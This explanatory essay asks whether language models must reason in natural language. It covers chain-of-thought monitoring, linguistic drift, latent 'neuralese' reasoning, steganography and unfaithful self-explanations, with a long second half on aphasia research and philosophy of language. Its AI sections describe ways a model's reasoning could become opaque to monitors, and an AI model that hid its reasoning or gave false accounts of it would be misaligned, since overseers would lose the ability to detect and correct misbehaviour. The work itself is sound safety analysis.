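# Whether Language Models Must Reason in Natural Language

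## What it means for a language model to reason in words

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Since late 2024, the leading models have worked through hard problems in writing before they answer. They mostly write in English or another natural language (one that people speak, write or sign), so people can usually follow the reasoning. Much of today's oversight of AI depends on this. Developers use automated monitors to search this written reasoning for plans to cheat or deceive. But the program works by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so it is not obvious that its reasoning has to be in words.

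Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether people need language to reason, and some of their best evidence comes from people who lost most of their language to a stroke and can still solve problems. The same question about language models became a public dispute in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model as a "looped transformer", a design that does more of its thinking before it writes anything. The news alarmed safety researchers, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* The two sides in such disputes often talk past each other because "reasoning in words" and "must" can each mean several things.

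### One sum through the network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when given the input "calc: 36+59=".

The model first splits the line into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or, as in this line, a number or a sign. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so the vector at the equals sign comes to contain information about 36 and 59. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations.

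Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel computations in the model's activations at the equals sign in "36+59=". One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. The model has in effect memorised this fact, as children memorise their addition tables. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This is a simplified picture, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that their method captures only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

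After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, here "95". One run of the network from the input to the next token is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the end of the input and runs the network again to choose the next one, repeating this until the answer is finished.

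In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information travels only upwards through a fixed number of layers. A later position can use what earlier positions computed, but only from layers below its own. A result that emerges at the top can therefore return to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from several leading AI companies, concludes that any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the text at some point, so the text acts as the model's working memory.

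### From a prompt to a training method

A language model can add two two-digit numbers in one forward pass, but word problems with several steps often needed more than one, at least for the models of 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt put a solved problem about tennis balls before the question as a demonstration. When the solved problem gave only its answer, the model answered 27. When it also spelled out the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. Once the model had written the 3, every later forward pass could use it as input from the bottom layer.

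Wei and colleagues called the text between question and answer a chain of thought, now often shortened to CoT. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with a similar earlier idea, "scratchpads" for intermediate computations, used mainly in work on programs.

Prompting of this kind relies on patterns that a model learned from human text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, can change those patterns. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how large-scale reinforcement learning taught it to use its chain of thought productively. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write a chain of thought that leads to correct answers.

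OpenAI gave few details of the method. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave many, and the first model it describes, R1-Zero, had very few ingredients. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the submitted program on test cases, and rewarded the attempts that passed. A second reward, of equal weight, went to attempts that marked off the reasoning from the answer with the right tags. The algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

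$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags correctly and 4 reach the right answer. The tag reward is the same for all of them and cancels out. If a right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes each right attempt more likely as a whole, including its reasoning. An attempt that ends in the right number gets the same reward whether its reasoning is clear English or gibberish.

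R1-Zero's training constrained its wording only weakly. It started from a model that had learned from human text, and the algorithm penalized it for straying from a reference copy of the model. But DeepSeek-AI gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the wording could still drift gradually. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language.

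OpenAI chose not to shape the wording of o1's reasoning because it wanted to monitor the chain of thought, and it believed this would work only if nobody trained the chain to please users or comply with policy. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that, since training shapes the chain only through its contribution to the answer, the chain may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI also withheld the raw text from users and showed them a summary written by a model. This matters for outsiders who hope to monitor the reasoning because, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a summary can lose the hedging and backtracking of the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

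### Four forms that reasoning can take

If the reward doesn't depend on the wording, the reasoning doesn't have to stay in ordinary prose. It can take at least four forms. The first two examples below are real model output, and the last two are made up for illustration.

| Form | What carries the reasoning | One line of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | Words in their usual senses | "They bought 6 more apples, so they have 3 + 6 = 9." |
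| Drifted text | Words in odd senses or broken grammar | "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" |
| Learned code | Discrete symbols whose meanings arise in training | K7 K31 K7 K2 |
| Vectors | Lists of numbers, never turned into tokens | (0.12, −1.87, 0.44, …) |

The drifted line comes from o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, takes it from a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. Linguistic drift is the gradual slide of a chain of thought towards text like this. Drifted text began as human language, so a patient reader may recover some of its meaning. A learned code lacks this starting point because its symbols never had a human use. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* draws the same boundary, counting tokens as natural language only if their meanings originated in pretraining,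 the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict human text. That rules out "abstract CoT", a 2026 method of Ramji and colleagues, and COCONUT, a 2024 method of Hao and colleagues in which the model feeds its own vectors back in as input instead of writing words.

In a sense, all of a language model's computing happens in vectors. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, found 95 in its activations without writing any intermediate steps. In the fourth form, which researchers call latent reasoning, the model also passes the results of each step to the next as vectors, without converting them into tokens, for as many steps as the problem needs. This is attractive because a vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more information than a token, which conveys at most about 17 bits when chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 to 200,000.

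The terminology here is inconsistent. *Neuralese* properly refers to messages or reasoning steps in a network's own vectors, but *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, notes that some people use the word for an alien language made of tokens. Schulz (2025) distinguishes neuralese from "encoded reasoning", which in his usage includes both linguistic drift and steganography, the hiding of a second message inside innocent-looking text. Steganography is hard to place in any table like the one above because the text would look like ordinary prose but work as a code.

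### Legible, faithful, monitorable

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it wrongly described the method taught in school, answering that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The computation they traced involved no carrying, only the rough estimate and the last-digit table. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation probably differs from the computation because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them in its activations, with no such guide.

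The model's account is perfectly legible. Legibility is how easily a person or another model can read and follow a piece of reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, regardless of whether the reasoning is correct. But the account lacks faithfulness, which is how far the text reflects what produced the answer. According to Li and colleagues, a step is faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output.

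Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model did or intends from the available material. It depends on who the monitor is and what they want to know. The schoolbook steps are enough to check whether 95 is correct, but they mislead someone who wants to know what procedure the network runs, perhaps to predict which sums it will get wrong. Reasoning can also be monitorable despite a low legibility grade. Emmons and colleagues give a low grade to a chain of thought in Chinese if the user wrote in English, yet it may contain every step of the reasoning, and a monitor that reads Chinese could follow it easily.

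The model described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so its account is strictly speaking an explanation rather than a chain of thought, and it does not show that chains of thought are generally fiction. When a problem is too long for one forward pass, the model needs its intermediate tokens, and they have to carry information it can use. Emmons and colleagues grade only hard problems because on easy ones the written steps may be a rationalisation that did not affect the answer.

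### Three senses of "must"

"Language models must reason in natural language" can be a claim about what reasoning requires. One clear case of reasoning without language, in a person or a machine, would refute that claim. Studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, are therefore relevant, as are measurements of how much a model can work out inside its activations. The working-memory argument of Korbak and colleagues is also relevant, but it shows only that long reasoning in a standard transformer has to pass through *tokens*. A different architecture could do without them. Korbak and colleagues also point out that their argument doesn't require the tokens to keep their English meanings. They expect readable text on empirical grounds, because models pick up a strong habit of ordinary usage from the human writing they learn from.

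The claim that language models must reason in natural language can also be a prediction that they will keep doing so as developers train them harder and redesign them. Studies of the human brain provide little evidence about this. Models could keep using words without needing them, or could stop using them, even though they help, because another method takes less compute. The evidence has to come from training runs that show how the text changes as reinforcement learning continues, when a developer rewards shorter chains, or when a new architecture lets the model store intermediate results elsewhere. This evidence goes out of date quickly because a single new training method can change the results.

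Finally, "must" can express an obligation on developers rather than on models. Whether developers have this obligation depends partly on how much misbehaviour monitors would miss if they couldn't read the chain of thought, whether overseers have any other way to detect it, and what developers give up by keeping models to words. DeepSeek-AI, for example, found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made it perform slightly worse. Someone also has to judge how much performance a readable chain of thought is worth. If the first claim were true and reasoning were impossible without words, the obligation would be unnecessary, because models would reason in words whatever developers did.

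## What people with severe aphasia can still work out

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, usually from a stroke on the left side of the brain, which most people mainly depend on for language. As Wilson explains in *Acquired Language Disorders* (2025), aphasia affects language itself, in any combination of speaking, understanding, reading and writing. It differs from deafness and from poor control of the speech muscles. Deaf people who sign develop much the same disorders after similar damage.

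Some people with aphasia keep much of their vocabulary but cannot build or understand sentences, a condition called agrammatism. Researchers test for it with reversible sentences such as "The man killed the lion", in which either could be the killer and only the grammar shows which one is. The patient hears or reads the sentence and chooses between two pictures. Someone who knows the words "man", "lion" and "killed" but has no grammar will be right about half the time.

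If people reason in sentences, someone who can no longer put a sentence together should be unable to reason. Group studies find that patients with worse aphasia tend to do worse on reasoning tests, but a stroke can damage two neighbouring areas at once, so two abilities may fail together without either depending on the other. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient has lost language and still reasons well. One clear dissociation is stronger evidence than a correlation across a hundred patients, because it shows directly that reasoning can go on without language. For the case to be clear, the patient must have lost the kind of language that the reasoning supposedly uses, and the test must require reasoning.

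### Finding the language network

Studies of patients show what a brain can do without language, but not whether healthy people use language when they reason. Researchers study this with functional MRI, a scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen as parts of the brain become more active.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a language network of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds when people listen, read, speak, write or follow sign language. Sentences produce the strongest response, lists of unconnected words a weaker one, and lists of made-up words the weakest. The network therefore seems to handle both word meanings and sentence structure, and anyone who thinks in language would presumably need both.

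The network's exact position varies from person to person, and areas with quite different functions lie right next to it, so researchers who average many brains can easily mistake a neighbouring area for part of the network. They avoid this with a localizer, a short task that finds the network in each person. The participant reads sentences and strings of made-up words in the scanner, and the researchers mark the areas that respond more to the sentences. They can then measure those same areas while the participant does something else, such as a logic puzzle.

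### Logic puzzles in the scanner

Earlier work had used this method to study arithmetic, music and social reasoning, but had paid less attention to formal logic. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 healthy adults while they worked on three kinds of logic puzzle. Each kind had two versions, one demanding more reasoning.

In the induction task, 17 participants saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule, and the participants applied it to two more lists. In the deduction task, 23 participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. An easier problem might have the premises "If the cup is full, then it is not red" and "The cup is full", and the conclusion "The cup is not red". Harder problems required participants to reason backwards, for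 example from "If the cup is full, then it is not red" and "The cup is red" to "The cup is not full". In the matrix task, 17 participants looked at four geometric patterns and picked the odd one out, which took some reasoning in the harder version but only careful looking in the easier one.

If people reason in language, the language network should respond more strongly to puzzles that require more reasoning. The table shows the extra response that Kean and colleagues measured across the whole network, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero.

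| What the researchers compared | Extra response | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences, against made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule, against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder syllogisms, against easier ones | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder patterns, against easier ones | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Only induction produced a reliable extra response from the language network, about a sixth as large as the response to sentences. The network was no more active even while participants searched for a rule than when they read made-up words. Participants were slower and less accurate on the harder syllogisms and patterns, but these produced no reliable extra response.

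The network responded about as strongly to the syllogisms themselves as to ordinary sentences of similar length, which makes sense because the participants had to read them. But the easier syllogisms also require deduction, so the comparison between easy and hard ones would miss any contribution that language made equally to both. Kean and colleagues also allow that the network might take part too briefly for functional MRI to detect. The scans are therefore stronger evidence that extra reasoning does not require extra language than they are that language plays no part at all.

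The reasoning did engage other parts of the brain. The multiple demand network, which consists of frontal and parietal areas on both sides, responds to many kinds of difficult mental work. Kean and colleagues located it in each participant with a memory task that required keeping track of four or eight squares in a grid. The network responded more when participants searched for a rule than when they applied one, and more to hard patterns than to easy ones. It did not respond reliably more to harder syllogisms, which engaged several frontal and parietal areas outside both this network and the language network. So the brain seems to use different systems even for different kinds of logical reasoning.

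### The same puzzles without grammar

Kean and colleagues also tested two men with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas that normally support language. S.A., aged 78, had developed aphasia more than thirty years earlier, after an infection beneath the membranes around his brain. G.S., aged 50, had developed it after a stroke. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great difficulty telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

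The two men did the induction task on paper. One of its rules turns the list 5 7 into 7 5 7, and the next problem might ask what 8 6 3 should become. Someone who thinks the rule is "copy the last number to the front" will write 3 8 6 3, while someone who thinks it is "write the list backwards and then forwards again, using the first number only once" will write 3 6 8 6 3. Both guesses fit the first example, so the participant has to choose one, learn whether it was right and try again on another list. Each rule had up to 14 problems, but testing stopped once the participant got four in a row right. Four correct answers in a row are unlikely to be luck, since participants had to write out each list themselves.

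S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither differed reliably from a control group of 40 healthy people of similar age, who did ten rules each. This comparison is fairly weak, because a statistical test on a single patient will detect only a large deficit. But the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language* (2026) also describes the men using gestures or a sketch to convey rules they had worked out. G.S. drew one rule that inserts each number's position after it, so 6 8 would become 6 1 8 2.

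Their scores on matrix puzzles are more striking. In these puzzles, which are part of a standard intelligence test, the person chooses one of five pieces to complete a pattern. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. Adjusted for age, these scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average, roughly the top 1% and the top 4%. Both may have done even better before they lost their language, but they plainly still had a great deal of reasoning ability.

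The study gives less direct evidence about deduction in these patients. Syllogisms are made of sentences, so S.A. and G.S. could not take that test. Matrix puzzles require some deduction to rule out pieces that break the pattern, but they also require induction to find the pattern. Kean and colleagues therefore call for a purely deductive test that uses no words.

### Sums, causes and other people's beliefs

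Two decades earlier, when S.A. was 57, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied arithmetic in him and two other men with severe aphasia, S.O. and P.R., in *Agrammatic but numerate*. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics, while S.A. and P.R. had about ten years of schooling.

Some linguists had proposed that mathematics gets its structure from grammar. Order can matter in a calculation as it does in a sentence. 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, just as swapping the man and the lion in "the man killed the lion" changes who dies. Brackets can also sit inside an expression as a clause sits inside a sentence. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right will get 24 instead of 6. Varley and colleagues gave the three men both kinds of problem, along with multiplication tables for 13, 15 and 18, which people rarely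 learn by heart.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences, out of 100 (guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in either order, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in either order, out of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Unfamiliar multiplication tables, out of 36 | 36 | 32 | 33 |

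The men made a fair number of mistakes with brackets, but very few came from working left to right: four for S.A., one for S.O. and two for P.R. They also grasped that there is always another number between any two. The researchers asked them for a number between 1 and 2, then repeatedly for a bigger one still below 2. S.A. answered correctly in all 30 trials, S.O. in 29 and P.R. in 19. The researchers let the men write down intermediate steps in their calculations, so some of the work was on paper, but in digits rather than words.

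The men also don't seem to have calculated in number words. S.A. had trouble matching spoken numbers to digits, getting 71% right for numbers up to 20 and only 46% for numbers from 20 to 100. If he had calculated in spoken words, this difficulty should have caused mistakes in his arithmetic, but he got 19 out of 20 problems right in each of the four basic operations.

Imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012) found that algebra and natural language draw on different parts of the brain. Computer code has words and a grammar, but Ivanova and colleagues (2020) found that people rely mainly on the multiple demand network, rather than the language network, to understand it. Liu and colleagues (2020) found that code and formal logic share frontal and parietal areas.

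Reasoning about the everyday world has also survived severe aphasia. Varley and Siegal (2000) reported a patient with agrammatism who could reason about causes and about what other people believe. The causal tests used pictures, which helps keep language out of the task. The language network doesn't seem to do the causal reasoning when healthy people read stories in a brain scanner either. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* reports that this network responded more to pairs of sentences with no causal link than to pairs that invited the reader to infer a cause, possibly because the unconnected pairs were harder to read.

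Reasoning about beliefs is a tougher test for the view that grammar is unnecessary, because people usually describe a belief by putting one clause inside another, as in "She thinks that the keys are in the drawer." In a false-belief task, someone moves the keys while she is away, and the patient has to work out where she will look. A second-order task asks what one person thinks another person believes. Apperly and colleagues (2006) tested a patient, P.H., who had severe trouble with sentences of this form. P.H. performed almost perfectly on first-order tasks and passed a second-order task that used no words.

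Some patients appear in several of these studies, because people with such severe aphasia and such good reasoning are rare. S.A. took part in both the arithmetic and the logic studies, and he and P.R. also appear in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. In that study, healthy people's language network responded when they thought about events without using words, but patients with extensive damage to that network could still do the task. Activity in a scan therefore doesn't prove that the active area is necessary.

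### When language and reasoning fail together

S.A. and G.S. reason better than most people with aphasia. In *Is Relational Reasoning Dependent on Language?* (2010), Baldo, Bunge and colleagues gave matrix puzzles to 107 people who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain. On puzzles that needed only visual matching, patients with aphasia scored 91% and those without it scored 97%. The gap was wider on puzzles that required combining two or more changing features, where the scores were 44% and 73%. Across all the patients, language scores correlated with this kind of reasoning at 0.54, so differences in language could statistically account for about 29% of the differences in reasoning.

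Other tests gave similar results. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" as the patient sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and changes the rule without warning. Baldo and colleagues reported in 2005 that, among 41 stroke patients, those with worse language did worse on this test but not on a task that involved copying patterns with blocks. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports results from the card test for 81 patients. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 possible sorts, against 4.4 for the others. In a second test, 60 patients put pictures in order to tell a story, and those with aphasia earned 35% of the points, against 61% for the others. Understanding of speech was the only language skill that reliably predicted success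 at card sorting. It also predicted success at ordering pictures, though more weakly.

Number skills show the same pattern. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* is one of several works to report that many people with aphasia struggle with numbers. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, tested 104 people with left-side strokes. Their ability to judge which of two clouds had more dots was unrelated to aphasia severity, but their skill with exact numbers was closely related to it. Poor skill with exact numbers was also associated with damage to known language areas, but this link disappeared when Duricy and colleagues adjusted for aphasia severity.

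Kean and colleagues reply that areas for language lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke is likely to damage both. The patients with the worst aphasia will therefore tend to be the worst reasoners as well. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage in several analyses, but this does not answer an objection about its location. In their 2010 paper, they acknowledged that language and reasoning might depend on separate networks that overlap in the same part of the temporal lobe.

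Duricy and colleagues argue that Varley's patients and the imaging studies show people calculating by learned procedures, while their own tests cover a broader knowledge of exact numbers, including simple arithmetic facts and conversion between number words and digits. This difference may well explain why their result conflicts with the cases of preserved arithmetic, but it also makes their result weaker evidence against reasoning without language. Part of their score came from pointing to a number that the tester read aloud and from writing numbers to dictation. S.A. would probably have lost points on both, yet he could calculate well when he could see the digits.

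### How much language the patients had left

In their 2015 paper, Baldo and colleagues make the stronger objection that patients with agrammatism are the wrong people to test, because they have lost grammar but kept much of the rest of language. The test scores support this description of the patients. In 2005, S.A. matched 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, where guessing would give about 17, and the other two men did about as well. Baldo and colleagues suspect that such patients can still talk to themselves silently, and that this inner speech helps them reason.

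Baldo and colleagues regard people with Wernicke's aphasia as a better test. These people speak fluently but make little sense, and they understand little of what others say. The researchers searched their own records for anyone with this kind of severe loss who still reasoned well. They found none on the card test, where every patient with Wernicke's aphasia or a related condition that also impairs comprehension completed at most one sort. They found a partial exception on the picture test, a patient with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 70%, above the 61% average of stroke patients without aphasia.

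Given this objection, the case studies show only that a person can reason without being able to build or understand sentences, not that a person can reason without any words at all. Still, it's hard to see how isolated words could be enough for this reasoning. The rule that turns 5 7 into 7 5 7 depends on how the numbers are arranged, and a silent list of words such as "last", "copy" and "front" wouldn't specify what to copy where unless the person could also relate the words to each other. S.A. could also still do arithmetic despite his errors with number words. And in healthy people, the language network responds to single words as well as to sentences, but it barely responds when they search for a rule.

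Poor reasoning in Wernicke's aphasia is ambiguous in the same way as the group correlations, because the damage may have reached areas that support reasoning directly. According to Baldo and colleagues, P.H. did very badly on card sorting and similar tests despite passing the false-belief tasks. Either card sorting needs something that reasoning about beliefs does not, or the stroke damaged something besides language. A patient with severe Wernicke's aphasia who could solve the list rules would be much better evidence than another correlation.

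The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Baldo and colleagues say they do not consider language indispensable to reasoning. They think it helps, perhaps by keeping information in mind, and they cite experiments in which healthy people reason less well while repeating nonsense syllables. Kean and colleagues also accept that words, like digits and diagrams, can help by letting people record partial results. The cases of S.A. and G.S. show that an adult can reason without working grammar, at least when finding rules and completing patterns, but two patients cannot show how many people with aphasia reason normally.

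Both men had also spoken English for decades before they lost it. Language may have helped them learn to reason in the first place, and Kean and colleagues say their study does not address this. Evidence from children is mixed. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) reported early signs of logical reasoning in infants who could not yet speak, while Mody and Carey (2016) found that children as old as two and a half failed at simple problems of the form "A or B; not A; so B". They might have failed because their language was weak, or equally because their attention and self-control were still developing.

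Baldo and colleagues describe a woman, Chelsea, who comes closer to a test of reasoning without early language. She was born deaf and had no exposure to spoken or signed language until she was 32, after which she learned many words but very little grammar. On matrix puzzles, she solved every item that needed only visual matching but just 20% of those that needed reasoning. She also did badly at putting pictures in order. She was average or better at jigsaws and at copying patterns with blocks, so she had no general difficulty with tests. But she had also never been to school, so her results cannot show whether her reasoning had needed language or schooling. Her parents and two of her sisters did well on the same kinds of test. Baldo and colleagues point out that her parents had little education, but they had still reached the sixth and ninth grades.

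## Whether language serves thought or communication

People with severe aphasia can solve logic puzzles that they could not explain in a sentence, yet healthy people seem to talk to themselves for much of the day. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had volunteers note what was in their minds whenever they heard a bleep. Carruthers reports in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002) that every healthy volunteer described silent speech at some of the bleeps. The rates ranged from 7% to 80%, and most people reported it at more than half of the bleeps. The samples were small, and people who assume that thought consists of words may report words that were never there.

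The philosopher Carruthers distinguishes two views of what inner talk does. On the communicative conception, language only carries thoughts into and out of the mind, and thinking happens in some other form. On the cognitive conception, language is also used in thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues defend the first view, though they say that language is "primarily" for communication and accept that it could have both functions.

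### Three premises

Fedorenko and colleagues' first premise is that thought does not need language. Their main evidence is the patients and brain scans, but they also note that infants who cannot yet speak, as well as apes, crows, elephants and octopuses, solve problems without it. The premise covers only the kinds of thinking that researchers have tested. Fedorenko and colleagues allow that someone may yet find a task that engages the language areas and that people with aphasia cannot do.

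The second premise is that good language does not guarantee good thinking. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have some degree of intellectual disability, but their language is close to typical. Schizophrenia and some brain injuries can disturb reasoning and leave language intact. The aphasia cases alone could be explained by language being more fragile than reasoning, but that explanation doesn't work if each ability can fail while the other survives.

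The third premise is that languages have the properties of an efficient code for communication. They are easy to produce and understand, even with some noise, and children can learn them. For example, common words and words that carry little information tend to be short. English speakers say "the" far more often than "thermometer", so a short "the" saves them a lot of effort.

Words that belong together in meaning also tend to stand close together. In "Lana ate five apples", "five" depends on "apples" but has no direct link to "Lana". Linguists measure the length of a dependency as 1 plus the number of words between the two linked words. The sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas" has seven dependencies of length 1 and three of length 2, a total of 13. Fedorenko and colleagues compare this total with the totals for the same sentence under other rules of word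 order.

| Rule for ordering words | Total length |
|---|---|
| Verb before its object, "to" before its noun (English) | 13 |
| Verb after its object, "to" after its noun (Japanese) | 15 |
| Verb before its object, "to" after its noun | 20 |
| Verb after its object, "to" before its noun | 22 |

Few languages use either of the last two orders. Sentences are harder to say and follow when grammatically linked words are far apart, and in data from 37 languages, these words are closer together in real sentences than in randomly scrambled versions.

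### What the premises leave open

The first premise, if true, refutes the claim that all thought requires language. But language could still serve thought without being necessary for it, just as a pencil helps people add up a bill they could add in their heads. The second premise counts only against the view that having language is enough for reasoning, because language could be essential to reasoning without being enough for it.

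The third premise shows that communication has shaped languages, which is compatible with people also thinking in them. Short words and short dependencies would be just as useful to someone talking silently to themselves. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that other views also predict some of these properties.

Ambiguity is a better test. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that a system designed for communication would avoid it. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity makes communication more efficient. A listener can usually tell from the context whether "water" means a drink or something one does to plants, so speakers can use one short word for both. Thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous, which would be strange if people thought in words. This is a fair argument against words as the medium of thought, but not against words as an aid to it, since someone who writes "bank"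 on a shopping list knows which kind they meant.

It also isn't obvious what it means for language to be "for" thought or communication. Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claim about why language first evolved, since a trait can evolve for one reason and later serve another. Carruthers makes a similar point about vision. When asked what shape the capital letter A encloses, most people probably picture the letter and see a triangle. They use a system for seeing to answer a question about something they aren't looking at, and they could similarly use a system for talking to think. The comparison is a good one, but brain activity doesn't support it well for language. Many of the same visual areas are active when people imagine things as when they see them, whereas the language network is mostly inactive when people reason.

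### Chomsky's case for an instrument of thought

Chomsky (2016), in *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language*, uses the structure of sentences to argue the opposite, that language primarily serves thought. Chomsky proposes that the mind builds sentences with a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into an unordered set. Merging "read" and "books" gives {read, books}. Merge can then combine that set with another item, and can repeat this without limit. The finished structure goes to the mental systems that plan and draw inferences. A secondary process, externalization, puts the words in order and turns them into speech or signs.

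The evidence comes from sentences such as "Birds that fly instinctively swim", where "instinctively" can modify either verb. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", it can only modify "swim". "Fly" is fewer words away, but it sits inside the phrase "birds that fly", so "swim" is closer in the structure of the sentence. Choosing the nearest word would be a much simpler rule, but Chomsky holds that no language uses it. His explanation is that the inner system has no word order, so it can't measure distance by counting words.

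Chomsky's other main example is "Which book will John read?" In the inner structure, "which book" occurs both at the front and after "read", as its object. Speakers drop the second copy, so listeners have to work out where the phrase belongs. Chomsky concludes that language suits the demands of thought even where this makes communication harder, and that communication is a peripheral use of language.

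Neither example quite supports such a broad conclusion. Dropping a word saves the speaker work but gives the listener more, and an efficient code has to balance the two. Nested structure would also help communication if the thoughts people want to convey are nested. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that the structure of language may simply reflect structure that thought already had. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply in Chomsky's tradition, Watumull argues that language is no more "for" anything than art is, but that it creates thoughts as well as expressing them.

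A follower of Chomsky could say that people with aphasia have lost only externalization and still have the inner system. Fedorenko and colleagues think this unlikely, because the language network appears to store knowledge of the language itself, and the patients they cite have trouble both producing and understanding it. Even if some inner system does survive, it would have no sounds or word order, and the patient couldn't use it to understand "The man killed the lion", so thinking in it would hardly count as thinking in English.

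### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in a mental language that has its own grammar and is distinct from any language they speak. As Munroe explains in *Talking to Ourselves*, the classic arguments for this view rest on two features of thought. Thought is productive, meaning that people can think an unlimited number of new things. It is also systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Both features make sense if thoughts consist of parts that people can rearrange.

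Carruthers gives a version of the argument that involves no speech. Chimpanzees keep track of who has groomed whom and who has recently fallen out with whom. When two allies quarrel, a chimpanzee watching them has to change its idea of their relationship but not of who they are. It is hard to see how the chimpanzee could do this unless it represented individuals and relationships separately and could recombine them.

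Fodor would therefore agree with Fedorenko and colleagues that people don't need English to think, and with Chomsky that thoughts are structured like sentences. The evidence from the patients is consistent with this view but doesn't confirm it, because S.A. could have solved the list puzzles with mental symbols, with patterns of activity like those in an artificial neural network, or with both. Fedorenko and colleagues treat this as an open question.

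Munroe thinks that Fodor's language of thought lacks evidence and that natural language can do its job wherever thought needs a medium. People can see and touch a dog but not the number 523, and Munroe argues that they can think about exact whole numbers only by using a code such as English number words. Silent words would then be the medium of these thoughts. Brain imaging gives the idea some support, since several meta-analyses found that abstract concepts tend to activate language areas more than concrete ones do.

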